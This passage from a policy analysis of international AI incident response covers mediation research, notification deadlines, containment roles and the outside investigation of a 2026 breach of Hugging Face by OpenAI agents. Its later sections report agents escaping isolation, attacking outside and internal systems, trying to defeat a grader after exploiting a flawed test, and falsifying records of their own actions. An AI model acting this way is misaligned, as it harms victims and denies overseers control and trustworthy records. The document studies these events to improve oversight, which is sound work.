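Hörner and colleagues attribute their disagreement with Fey and Ramsay to a difference in what each side doesn't know about the other. In their model it is the chance of winning, which matters to both sides, while in Fey and Ramsay's it is the other side's cost of war. Some of what is hidden after an AI incident resembles the chance of winning, because it affects how both sides would come out of a public quarrel. B may not know how damaging the company's logs would be to A, and A may not know how much B recorded.

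The conditions on the mediator are harder to meet. It must be unbiased, and both sides must trust it with secrets. It must also be able to commit to walking away. Hörner and colleagues concede that without this commitment, mediation may do no better than direct talks. A standing forum seems unlikely to abandon a dispute while hospitals are down. Secrecy suits a negotiation over compensation, but C and the hospitals at risk of being hit next need the facts. The model also has only two sides, while the constructed case has four governments and a company.

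There is also a case for a mediator meeting privately with each party several times. Gottardi and Mezzetti (2024), in *Shuttle Diplomacy*, model parties who learn only gradually what a settlement is worth to them. In their model, repeated private meetings always allow the parties to reach an efficient settlement, which a single round cannot guarantee. The events of July 2026 were similar in one respect, since neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face understood at first what its own records meant.

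### The record of mediated crises

Much of the statistical evidence comes from the International Crisis Behavior project, a data set of crises between states. According to Hörner and colleagues, mediators took part in 30% of the crises from 1918 to 2001 and in 46% of those from 1990 on. Fewer than half of the mediators were states acting alone.

Wilkenfeld, Asal and colleagues (2003), in *Mediating International Crises*, found that crises with a mediator ended in agreement more often than those without. They also ran an experiment in which 212 undergraduates played Ecuador and Peru in a simulated border dispute. Some pairs had no mediator, some had one who could only relay messages and act as a sounding board, and some had one who could offer aid or impose sanctions. Pairs with either kind of mediator reached agreement more often than pairs without one. But according to Fey and Ramsay, only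 mediators who could offer aid or impose sanctions shortened the crisis and left the players better off. Those who could only relay messages and act as a sounding board may even have lowered the average benefit.

*Mediation Style and Crisis Outcomes* (Beardsley, Quinn and colleagues, 2006) sorts historical mediators by what they did. Facilitators help the sides communicate, formulators propose terms, and manipulators use rewards and threats. Manipulation did the most to produce formal agreements and end crises, while facilitation did the most to reduce tension lastingly. An AI forum that issues no rulings and has no money to hand out would be limited to facilitation and formulation, so its founders should probably expect few signed agreements.

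The finding about lasting effects has since become less certain. *Agreement without peace?* (Beardsley, 2008) covers the same period and argues that mediation helps governments agree in the short run, but that the deal can weaken once the mediator's influence fades. *Sticks and carrots for peace* (Ruhe and Volg, 2021) questions the claim that heavy-handed mediation leads to instability. Beardsley's reply, *Clarifying the mediation dilemma*, disputes several of their points but accepts that lighter mediation does less for a stable peace than he had first reported.

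Mediators seem to succeed much more often when they know more about the two sides. Fey and Ramsay cite a study by the political scientist Burcu Savun, who rated mediators by how much independent information they were likely to have about the parties. Her model predicts success in 1.4% of cases when the mediator has no such information, 6% when it has a little, 18% at a medium level and 40% at a high level. Fey and Ramsay also examined a separate data set of 688 disputes, most of them after 1945, and found that mediators who only passed information between the parties had no significant effect on whether a dispute ended, while other kinds of mediation helped. For civil wars, *Third-party knowledge and success in civil war mediation* (2020) likewise argues that diplomats who know the country and the combatants do better.

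Governments choose when to let a mediator in, which weakens all of these comparisons. *Politics by Means Other than War*, a doctoral dissertation (Beardsley 2006), illustrates the problem with President Carter's mediation between Egypt and Israel at Camp David in 1978. Much of the willingness to make peace behind that apparent triumph was there before Carter began, since the two countries had already fought five wars and Egypt's president had visited Jerusalem the year before. In the war in the Democratic Republic of Congo from 1998 to 2002, several mediators failed before South Africa succeeded, but they had been given a nearly impossible case, with seven states and a number of rebel groups fighting. Beardsley finds that governments accept mediation when a deal is already within reach, or when they have a devious reason to, such as playing for time. Mediation still appears to help once his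 statistics account for this.

An AI forum could look effective simply because governments bring it the easier incidents. Suppose there are 100 incidents, 60 easy and 40 hard, and governments settle 90% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones with or without help. If they bring 50 easy incidents and 10 hard ones to the forum, 78% of the forum's cases will be settled, against 38% of the rest, even though the forum contributed nothing. Rohner, an economist at the University of Lausanne who reviewed the research on mediation and peace agreements, concludes that a causal effect of mediation has proven difficult to establish. Theory and data together support the narrower claim that outsiders who bring their own knowledge do better than those who bring only goodwill.

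### One body or ninety-one links

A convening body can also reduce the number of communication channels the parties need. Connecting every pair of *n* parties directly takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 channels, while connecting each party to a central body takes *n*.

| Parties | Separate two-way links | Links to one convening body |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 14 | 91 | 14 |

For two governments, a central body only adds overhead, which supports the argument for starting with a US–China channel. Fourteen governments, however, would need 91 bilateral links, each with its own operators and its own agreement about what counts as an incident. A convening body would reduce that to 14 links, and a fifteenth member would have to set up one link instead of 14.

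If the convening body fails, all 14 governments lose contact through it, whereas the failure of one of the 91 direct links between them cuts off only one pair. Suppose each line works 95% of the time and the body works 99% of the time. A message between two members has to cross two lines and the body, so it gets through about 89% of the time, compared with 95% for a direct link. If the two members also keep a direct link, at least one route works more than 99% of the time, provided that the failures are independent. They may well not be, because a government that stops answering its rival out of anger may stop answering the forum too.

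A central body also holds the secrets of 14 governments, so it is an excellent target for spies. Its host state could also cut it off or pressure its staff. Adding a second body in another country, with its own links to every member, would bring the total to 28 links. That is still less than a third of the 91 needed to connect every pair of members directly, but the two bodies can give different answers to the same question.

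### Who counts as uninvolved

Savun's results suggest that a party with no direct stake in the finding may be less useful. She measured a mediator's knowledge by its ties to the two sides (embassies, trade and military alliances), and those ties also give it reasons to care who wins.

**An ally of A** may have had nothing to do with the attack, but a finding that A ordered it could drag the ally into a war or force it to break a treaty. That is a direct stake, so the ally fails the test. In the table, a report of an accident from A's friend lowers B's suspicion only to 26%, while a report of an attack would raise it to 90%. This case fits an older model by Randall Calvert, in which advice is most informative when it goes against the adviser's known leaning. Kydd contrasts that model with his own theory. An ally should not examine the incident alone, but its signature on an unwelcome finding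 would be valuable.

**A state that buys A's models** may run its hospitals on the same system, so it wants to know what went wrong. It may also fear that A or the company will cut it off if it says anything unwelcome. It has much more at stake if its tax office would stop working without the model than if it could switch to another supplier within weeks. Disqualifying every state that buys a model would leave hardly any.

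A rival developer has the skills and equipment to understand the logs, which few governments can match. It also stands to win customers if the finding is harsh, and to see a competitor's secrets whatever the finding. But a rival can also benefit from a lenient finding. Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models ten days after OpenAI admitted to the Hugging Face breach, so a strict standard for one company would have been awkward for both. A rival's engineers could answer the examiners' technical questions without voting on the conclusion.

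**A UN agency** sells no models, but A and B may both be members and help fund it. Its leaders need their cooperation on other business. They also strongly want the crisis to end, which is the motive Kydd warns about. If the agency also has no technical staff, it depends on what the parties tell it, and Fey and Ramsay's result applies. It may be best suited to convening the parties and keeping the record while others examine the evidence.

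Some evaluators paid by an AI company know its systems better than any other outsider does. But they also hope for more work from the company, and it decides what they see. Invited outsiders can still disagree with their host, as METR did in August when its account of the agents' goals differed from OpenAI's. That disagreement did OpenAI little harm, though, and a finding that a government had ordered an attack would be a much harder test of an evaluator's independence. The forum could pay the evaluator directly and agree on access with the company beforehand, but this would not make an evaluator independent if it earns most of its income from the same company.

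None of the five fully passes, and it seems nobody will if "uninvolved" means having no interests at all. A few countries build frontier systems and most others buy them, and many of the people who can read a model's logs have worked for a developer or would like to. But B needs only a finding that A could not have dictated.

One reply is to balance the panel by side, with A and B each naming two members and the four choosing a chair. If B's own nominees sign a report that the attack was an accident, B has far more reason to believe it than if strangers had signed. In the table, the friend of B lowers B's suspicion to 3%. C and D would also want seats, however, and the arrangement works less well when the nominees split two against two, because the chair then decides alone and the governments must again judge one person's honesty.

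Another option is to make members disclose their interests. This lets B allow for members' bias, though it does not reduce that bias. If B mistakes a friend of A for a good examiner, it will conclude from a report of an accident that the risk has fallen to 9%, when the right figure is 26%. Disclosure has to cover past employers, shareholdings and research grants as well as nationality, and some of the best-qualified people may refuse to serve on those terms.

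The parties could also be allowed to reject panel members. B would find it harder to dismiss a panel that it had the chance to change. But unlimited rejections would let a guilty government prevent any inquiry by rejecting everyone, and even with a limit, enough parties could together reject the whole list. With a list of 12 names and three rejections each, A and B can remove at most six people, but if C and D can also reject three each, the four can remove all 12. The forum would need a longer list or fewer rejections, and a rule for filling any seats still empty after a day or two.

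## The first hours: notification and joint containment

A panel that takes a day or two to appoint its members would come too late to help a hospital whose systems are already failing. Before anyone can examine an incident, someone has to notice it, decide it is serious enough to report, tell the right people and stop it. In July 2026, noticing took the longest of these steps.

### Who sees it first

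Developers often detect incidents themselves. In September 2025, Anthropic caught a Chinese-linked group using its coding tool to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries. But outside researchers discovered in January 2026 that Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, had left its database open. They got in within three minutes. No developer's systems showed any sign of a Russian military intelligence campaign that used AI to mass-produce false news. Intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors pieced together the evidence of it.

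These cases come from Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, a preprint on when an AI incident should become an international matter. They argue that developers usually hold nearly all the early evidence and have the least reason to report it. The Hugging Face breach only partly fits this pattern. OpenAI had the logs, but the victim noticed the intrusion first and shut it down on its own, as KQED reported. OpenAI had described formal procedures for such events, with escalation thresholds and staff on call, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), but procedures like these start only once somebody has noticed an incident.

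A forum that accepted notices only from the developer's home state would therefore have heard nothing before 20 July. Under the International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, the World Health Organization (WHO) can take a report of a health threat from someone else and ask the government concerned to confirm it. That government must give a first reply within 24 hours. On 1 January 2020, WHO asked China about a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan. China missed the deadline, replying on 3 January, but WHO was able to ask without waiting for China to report the cases. In the constructed case, B needs a similar right to ask A for confirmation more than it needs a promise from A to volunteer the news.

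### Eight questions

Gomez and colleagues began with 27 possible considerations, taken from AI law and from fields such as finance and health, and kept eight. An assessor works through these eight questions in order and chooses to "escalate", which mobilizes an international response; to "alert", which sends information or offers help; or to take no action. They wrote in April 2026, so they could not have fitted the questions to the July breach. The answers for that breach are roughly as follows.

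1. *Was AI a causal factor?* Yes. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent system had attacked it, which is enough. If the assessor is unsure, the incident stays under review while someone gathers more evidence.
2. *Is the system in scope?* Yes, because the framework excludes no field. Gomez and colleagues are not consistent about this, though. In their own tests they discarded a case of military targeting as out of scope, although they thought it the most severe of the ten they tried.
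3. *Does it call for immediate escalation?* Three conditions do: an AI system has given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; someone has taken the weights of a dangerous model (the numbers that make it work) and nobody has confirmed containment; or the developer lacks a confirmed ability to correct the system or shut it down. On 16 July nobody knew who the developer was, so nobody could confirm that anyone had control. Read strictly, that means escalating at once. By 21 July OpenAI had recognized the agents as its own, and the answer was probably no.
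4. *Is it part of a pattern?* The assessor looks for earlier incidents with the same root cause and adds up their harm. The search goes back about 30 days for a technical cause such as a shared model, 60 days for a similar kind of deployment and 90 days for similar behavior in different models. Anthropic's models had broken into three organizations during tests that went back to April, and some of those break-ins may fall within the 90 days. But Anthropic did not disclose them until 30 July, so an assessor on 20 July would have found no match.
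5. *How bad is the harm?* The assessor first picks a category, such as physical injury, financial loss or privacy, and then rates the harm on a five-level scale. Level 4 ("severe") or 5 ("catastrophic") in any category means escalation. Gomez and colleagues put the open Moltbook database, with about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens, at level 2 or 3. The Hugging Face breach, which exposed internal datasets and credentials, probably belongs there too.
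6. *Does containing it require other countries?* Confirmed harm in two or more jurisdictions is enough to escalate. So is harm that is still spreading across a border, if stopping it requires action abroad or if nobody can reverse it. Other harm that is spreading across a border leads to an alert. The European Commission was still looking into this for the EU in October, so the question had no firm answer for months.
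7. *Does irreversible harm have consequences abroad?* The assessor considers whether anyone can stop the process, regain control, restore the system and repair the wider social damage. The share that nobody can recover is a number *D* between 0 and 1, and on the first day the assessor uses the worst value that the evidence allows. OpenAI could stop its agents and Hugging Face could replace its credentials, but nobody can take back access to a private dataset. Whether that mattered abroad is unclear.
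8. *Was it a near miss?* An alert goes out if the incident came close to level 4 or 5 and the same failure could happen elsewhere. Developers around the world download models from Hugging Face, and an intruder who had altered one could have done damage in many countries. Anthropic's disclosure suggests that other laboratories' tests can fail in a similar way. The answer here is probably yes.

An assessor would therefore probably have escalated on 16 July and sent only an alert five days later. That order seems right, as long as the first message asks people to check their logs and does not ask them to shut anything down.

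Gomez and colleagues left out intent because usually nobody can establish it in the first hours. The health regulations likewise cover an outbreak whether it is natural or deliberate. Leaving out intent would suit a forum well, because B could report that its hospitals are down without accusing A of anything.

The framework has had little testing. Its designers applied it to ten incidents, of which five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no action. They concede that other assessors might have answered some questions differently.

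### How incidents slip through

Existing laws use coarser criteria. Gomez and colleagues compared their questions with the EU AI Act and SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, and found three design patterns in these laws that cause incidents to be missed.

One approach is to wait for confirmed harm. Three of the four kinds of "critical safety incident" in SB 53 require it. Stolen weights and loss of control count only if someone is hurt or killed. A developer that discovers a theft cannot see what the thief does with the weights, so it may not know whether the theft qualifies. The third kind is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth kind, which requires no injury or damage, applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke this,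 and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

LawAI, a legal research group, concluded that only this last category could cover the Hugging Face breach, and was unsure whether it did. Jonathan Snow of the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, told a hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* reached a similar view of the laws in New York and Illinois. It added that even when these laws require a report, the report need contain little more than a summary.

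Laws also tend to apply their thresholds to each incident separately. In January 2026 people used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make sexualized images of others without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. No single image comes near a national threshold, let alone an international one. Gomez and colleagues would group such events by cause and assess the total. When the events involve several developers, someone would need to receive reports from all of them, a role nobody currently fills.

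The remaining pattern is a threshold in legal language that nobody can apply quickly. Under the AI Act, serious incidents include breaches of EU law obligations that protect fundamental rights, and an engineer on a night shift cannot decide whether one has occurred. Gomez and colleagues want regulators to agree on measurable substitutes beforehand and test them in tabletop exercises. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, a shorter account of the work by Gomez and Machado, also recommends mapping who can observe what at each stage of an incident.

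### Deadlines on paper

In the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A large developer that fails to report risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows about 72 hours.

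The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice translates this into deadlines in days, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved. The last column of the table shows when each deadline would have fallen for the Hugging Face breach if the rule had applied and the count had started on 20 July.

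| Rule | Who tells whom | How soon | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Developer tells the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if lives are at imminent risk | 4 August |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Developer tells the state | About 72 hours | 23 July |
| EU AI Act | Developer tells the EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay" | None fixed |
| EU code of practice | Developer tells the AI Office | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | 25 July |
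| Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (1986) | State tells affected states and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | "Forthwith" | None fixed |
| International Health Regulations | State tells WHO | 48 hours to assess, then 24 hours to notify | 23 July |

China's rules are vaguer. Companies that offer generative AI must inform the authorities "promptly" when they detect illegal content or misuse, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025). According to the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace: the FRONTIER Act*, the Act proposed in the US Congress would set a 72-hour reporting deadline, compared with 15 days in an earlier proposal, and three of its four reporting triggers would not require any harm to have occurred.

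None of the AI rules in the table requires anyone to warn a country outside the regulator's jurisdiction. California's emergency office must send the state legislature an annual report on critical safety incidents, the first due on 1 January 2027 (California Agency Reports, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*). How the office should sort the reports it receives was still an open question in November, when *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) listed it among the choices that will shape how California manages AI risks.

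The nuclear convention directly addresses warning other countries, and it exists because the Soviet Union did not warn them about Chernobyl. The reactor exploded early on 26 April 1986. Two days later a worker's shoes set off a radiation alarm at the Forsmark power plant in Sweden, and Moscow admitted the accident that evening. Governments adopted the convention in September, a month after Soviet experts explained the accident at a meeting in Vienna.

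Under the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, a state's first message has to give only the accident's nature, time and place. The state can add the likely cause, expected course and protective measures as it learns them. The IAEA passes the message on without investigating it or holding a vote, and every member names a contact who is reachable at any hour. An AI forum could copy nearly all of this. The same approach would also suit the Frontier Model Forum, which wants deadlines that do not require a finished analysis.

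The convention's weakness is that the state responsible for an accident decides whether it matters to other states. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied an accident had happened, and no government took responsibility.

The health regulations leave less to discretion. A few diseases, such as smallpox, always require notice. For anything else, a government answers four questions:

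- Is the public health impact serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

A country that answers yes to any two of the four questions must notify WHO. With the words "public health" removed, the same test would have required notification of the Hugging Face breach, because an attack by an unidentified AI system was unusual and on 16 July nobody could rule out that it would spread to other countries. A duty officer can answer the four questions in ten minutes, and in this case they would have worked better than SB 53's definitions, though they would also require notification of many events that turn out not to matter.

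Some people would like a single worldwide deadline. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, suggests about 72 hours and claims that aviation, nuclear power and public health already work this way. Only public health has such a deadline, with two stages that add up to 72 hours at most. The nuclear convention requires notice immediately, and the aviation rules require it with a minimum of delay.

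### Delays in practice

| Incident | From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Break-in begins, 11 July | Hugging Face announces it, 16 July | 5 |
| Hugging Face | Break-in begins, 11 July | OpenAI finds its own role and tells Hugging Face, 20 July | 9 |
| Hugging Face | Break-in begins, 11 July | OpenAI tells the public, 21 July | 10 |
| Four accounts on other services | OpenAI finds its own role, 20 July | OpenAI mentions them in public, 28 July | 8 |
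| Medicare | Incident, 18 June | Case comes to light, 10 September | 84 |
| Anthropic's three break-ins | Earliest tests, April | Anthropic discloses them, 30 July | At least 91 |

The AI notification deadlines start when an incident is discovered. Nine of the ten days before OpenAI's public statement had passed before the discovery, so a shorter deadline would not have helped.

Requiring developers to monitor their models might have helped more. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information (Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*), which closely describes the July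 breach.

Practice also varies by company. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute found no framework published by Google DeepMind for reporting serious incidents.

### Who can stop what

No single party can carry out every step of containment.

- The developer can halt the run, cancel the keys its agents use and search its logs for other victims. It cannot recall weights that someone has stolen or that it has published.
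- A cloud provider can freeze the machines, ideally after copying their memory, which is lost when the power goes off. It knows who rents a machine but may have no idea what is running on it.
- Network operators can block addresses. This is a blunt tool, since agents can move and innocent users may share the address.
- The affected organization can disconnect its systems and replace its passwords.
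- A state can order any of these companies to act, or seize the servers, but only on its own territory.

In the constructed case, the company in A can probably stop its model without help from D. If a thief is running a stolen copy, the company cannot stop it, and containment depends on D. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime already gives its members, over 70 countries, a procedure for part of this cross-border work. Each member keeps a contact on duty around the clock, and one member can ask another to make a company preserve data for at least 60 days while the formal request goes through. The United States and most of Europe are members, but China and Russia are not.

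The first steps can be over before any international body could meet. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers, and withdrew it after 78 minutes. Repairing the computers took days, because someone often had to restart them one by one, and administrators needed reliable instructions during that time. A forum would probably be more useful during the repairs than in the first hour.

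### How response teams pass on warnings

Computer emergency response teams, which handle cyberattacks and warn others about them, already do much of this work. Most countries have a national team, and many companies have their own. Their global association, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), was founded in 1990 and has several hundred member teams.

FIRST maintains the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that specify who may see a message. A message marked red is for the named recipients only. Amber lets them share it with people who need to know in their own organization and its clients, and a stricter form of amber excludes the clients. Green allows sharing with other defenders but not with the public, and clear allows sharing with anyone. The sender chooses the label. No treaty enforces it, but other teams will soon stop sending messages to a team that leaks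 them.

B could use these labels to divide its warning into three parts. It would send its detailed logs under red to the company in A and the response team in D. It would send the attacking addresses under amber to every national team, so that C could check whether its own failure was the same event. It would send advice to disconnect a particular program to all hospitals, with no restriction.

The network has two gaps. First, FIRST suspended its Russian and Belarusian members in March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, so it lost contact with teams in the countries that its other members trusted least. A forum for AI incidents would face the same pressure to suspend members. Second, the response teams know more about computer networks than about AI models. The members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and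 dangerous capabilities, but the agreement covered only the member companies, and in May 2026 the group was still exploring how to include governments.

A forum could connect the two networks. If one had existed on 16 July, it could have sent the attacker's addresses and the stolen credentials to a duty desk at every frontier developer, with 24 hours to search. OpenAI might then have recognized its agents on 17 July, three days earlier than it did. The break-in at Hugging Face had ended on 13 July, so earlier recognition would not have limited it, but the owners of the four other accounts could have been warned sooner. A three-day gain would matter far more if an attack were still spreading.

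### False alarms, dangerous details and speed

Every duty desk would also receive queries that lead nowhere. Suppose national teams look at 1,000 suspicious events a year, of which 10 are serious. With a loose filter that passes on 9 of the serious events and 5% of the rest, the forum would send about 50 false warnings. With a strict filter that passes on 6 of the serious events and 0.5% of the rest, it would send about 5.

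The better filter depends on what the message asks for. Suppose a missed incident causes 50 units of harm. If a false alarm causes 1 unit because engineers spend an afternoon searching logs, the loose filter leads to about 100 units of harm a year and the strict one about 205. If a false alarm causes 10 units because companies shut down working services, the loose filter leads to about 545 and the strict one about 250. A forum should therefore be quicker to ask companies to check than to ask them to shut down, which is a good reason to keep alerts separate from escalations.

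The Frontier Model Forum warns that broad definitions of an incident make important signals harder to spot, and it would keep the sharing of near misses voluntary. Gomez and colleagues accept that false alarms reduce confidence in the system, but their rule of assuming the worst about irreversible harm would produce more false alarms. The rule seems right for the first day, provided that someone revises the estimate the next day.

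A warning can also do harm. If a model has explained how to make a pathogen, a notice that includes the prompt would spread the method to every recipient. Details of an unpatched software flaw pose the same risk. Most recipients need to know only which system is affected, what signs to look for and what to do. But investigators need more detail to match records, as OpenAI and Hugging Face did in July. The full version should probably go only to the few people who can act on it. SB 53 similarly limits access to developers' reports on the internal use of their models to officials with a specific need to know.

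The remaining objection is that a multilateral body is too slow. Gomez and colleagues estimate that cross-border coordination takes hours to days, and cite research in which one harmful image spread through a very large network of AI agents far faster than any official could respond. They argue that containment in such cases depends on automatic mechanisms set up beforehand. Stock exchanges learned this in 2010, when interacting trading programs briefly wiped out almost $1 trillion in market value within 15 minutes. Exchanges now halt trading automatically when prices move too far.

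The IAEA does not vote before sending a notice, and an AI forum would not need to either. If it did, the objection that a forum is too slow would be decisive. The forum could do its slow work in advance by getting developers to agree to stop a test run when an agent reaches an outside system, and cloud providers to agree on whose request is enough to freeze a machine. They would also have to agree on who can lift a freeze, because a provider that froze the wrong machines could shut down a hospital in D that had nothing to do with the attack. The hospital's staff would need a number to call to get the machines running again.

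## Establishing what happened: inquiries by outsiders

In the constructed case, the hospitals in B and C could be running again within days while B still does not know whether A's government ordered the attack. A credible report from outsiders would do more to settle that question than A's denial. The fullest AI example so far is the outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach, but that case did not involve one government accusing another. The best evidence on inquiries between hostile states comes from the inquiries into a naval shooting in 1904 and the destruction of an airliner in 1983.

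### The steps of an inquiry

1. *Mandate.* Somebody decides which events and dates the investigators will examine, and whether they may assign blame. International aviation rules leave blame to separate proceedings and make prevention the sole aim of an accident investigation, according to the passages quoted in South Korea's *Final report* (2005) on the crash of an Air China airliner.
2. *Members.* The parties or the forum choose the investigators. An AI inquiry needs people who can read a model's logs and people whom B's government will believe, and these may not be the same people.
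3. *Access.* The investigators obtain documents, machines and witnesses, or find out which ones they cannot have.
4. *Testing.* They set out rival explanations and look for evidence that fits one better than the others. If A's government ordered the attack, the agents' instructions might name the hospitals. If the model acted on its own, the instructions should describe some other task, and the logs should show where the model departed from it. If a thief ran a stolen copy, the company's servers should have no record of the run.
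5. *Report.* They state what they found, how sure they are, what they could not determine and where they disagreed.
6. *Publication.* Somebody decides who may read the report and what to remove from it first.

A party can distort an inquiry at any of these steps without lying. This is probably easiest when the mandate is set, because even honest investigators may never examine a question the mandate leaves out.

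### The evidence an AI incident leaves

| Evidence | What it can show | Who holds it | What outsiders can check without trusting the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent logs, including the reasoning the model wrote out | What the agents did, and apparently why | Developer | The actions, against the victim's records; the reasoning hardly at all |
| Instructions | Whether anyone told the agents to attack | Developer, or the customer who ran them | Little, unless a customer kept a copy |
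| System configuration | Which safeguards were on and what the agents could reach | Developer; the cloud provider has part of it | The provider's settings for machines and networks |
| Network records | When the traffic passed, and between which machines | Affected organization, cloud provider, network operators | A great deal, because several parties have separate copies |
| The model itself | Whether it would do the same again | Developer, or anyone if the weights are public | Its behavior, but only if the weights are public |

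Network records are the easiest evidence to verify but the least informative about intent. Hugging Face's log of the attack did not show whose agents carried it out, or why. The agents' instructions and written reasoning bear most directly on B's question, but the developer holds most of them. The reasoning is also imperfect evidence, because the text a model writes before acting does not always reflect what drives its behavior.

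A model can act differently each time it gets the same instructions, so investigators need to test it many times to learn how often it goes wrong. They also need to confirm that they have the right model, which they could do by checking its weights against a fingerprint that the developer had given to a third party before the incident.

### The METR and Redwood investigation

Two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Redwood Research's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, spent six days at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. OpenAI granted them access, at first for a single two-day visit from 29 to 31 July, and then invited them back for 5–6 August and 15–16 August. METR took no payment, though the investigators used about $400,000 worth of free computing on OpenAI's models.

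OpenAI set the period the investigators would cover, 26 June to 13 July. In the following days, the agents went on to break into parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which was outside the mandate. The mandate also excluded the extent of the damage, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and its plans to fix them. The investigators had seven questions to answer, including one OpenAI had added about whether the design of the test contributed to the behavior.

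METR had published a longer list of questions for such investigations the day before the first visit. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wanted investigators to trace misbehavior to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's remedies would work. METR acknowledged that this could take weeks or months. At OpenAI, the investigators did not examine how training had produced the behavior or whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances.

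The evidence grew with each visit. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, the logs of individual agents, which its staff had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps, it supplied a much broader set. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and a copy of the message board on which the agents had communicated. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. The extra visits also let the investigators correct mistakes. For some time they thought "PHASEONE", a word used throughout the messages, was a stage of a project, but on the third visit they learned it was an agent's name.

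Outside investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. People had previously believed that only one or two were responsible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

The investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand the automated scorer that would grade them. Many agents had been given tasks that an error in the test made impossible. Within hours they had found a way to produce the expected answers, but they believed the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. Agents that already had the answers had little reason to steal an answer key, which makes METR's reading more plausible than OpenAI's original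 one. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built the check the agents were trying to defeat. No one could have worked this out from Hugging Face's records alone.

METR was frank about the limits of its work:

- *Coverage.* The investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. They estimated from this that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.
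- *Tampering.* In roughly 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified the record of some of their own actions. The cases that METR found were small and easy to spot, but it could not rule out others that it had missed.
- *Dependence on AI.* Many transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long, so the investigators had AI agents read most of them. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. One of them overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR could not exclude the possibility that Sol had deliberately misled it.
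- *The missing model.* An unreleased prototype was the main model behind the incident and produced about nine in ten of the transcripts in the broader set. The investigators could not run it, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.

### Were the investigators uninvolved?

METR and Redwood had no part in the breach and received no fee that could depend on their findings. The computing credits matter less than their value suggests, because the investigators used them up on the investigation. But METR depends on good relations with AI companies, which decide whether to give it access. It wrote that concern about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future had affected its judgment calls in drafting, editing and redaction, though it stood by its substantive conclusions.

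OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and it commented on emphasis and tone. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, a copy of the report on the forum LessWrong, called these terms extremely restrictive. The commenter wanted OpenAI to give a neutral party the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a crash, and to let that party control its own text.

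Even under those terms, readers got more from the outsiders than from the company. OpenAI had hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its main findings, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. But OpenAI's own account quoted almost none of the models' reasoning, as the commentary *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* pointed out. METR's excerpts let readers judge some of the evidence for themselves.

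The arrangement worked reasonably well because OpenAI had already admitted the agents were its own. In the constructed case, B would suspect the host of lying about what the investigators had come to examine. A mandate that stopped at a date chosen by the company, or left out contacts with A's government, would be useless to B even if the investigators were honest. The same three people could still do the work, but a forum would have to set the questions, the access and the right to publish before they arrived.

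### The Dogger Bank commission

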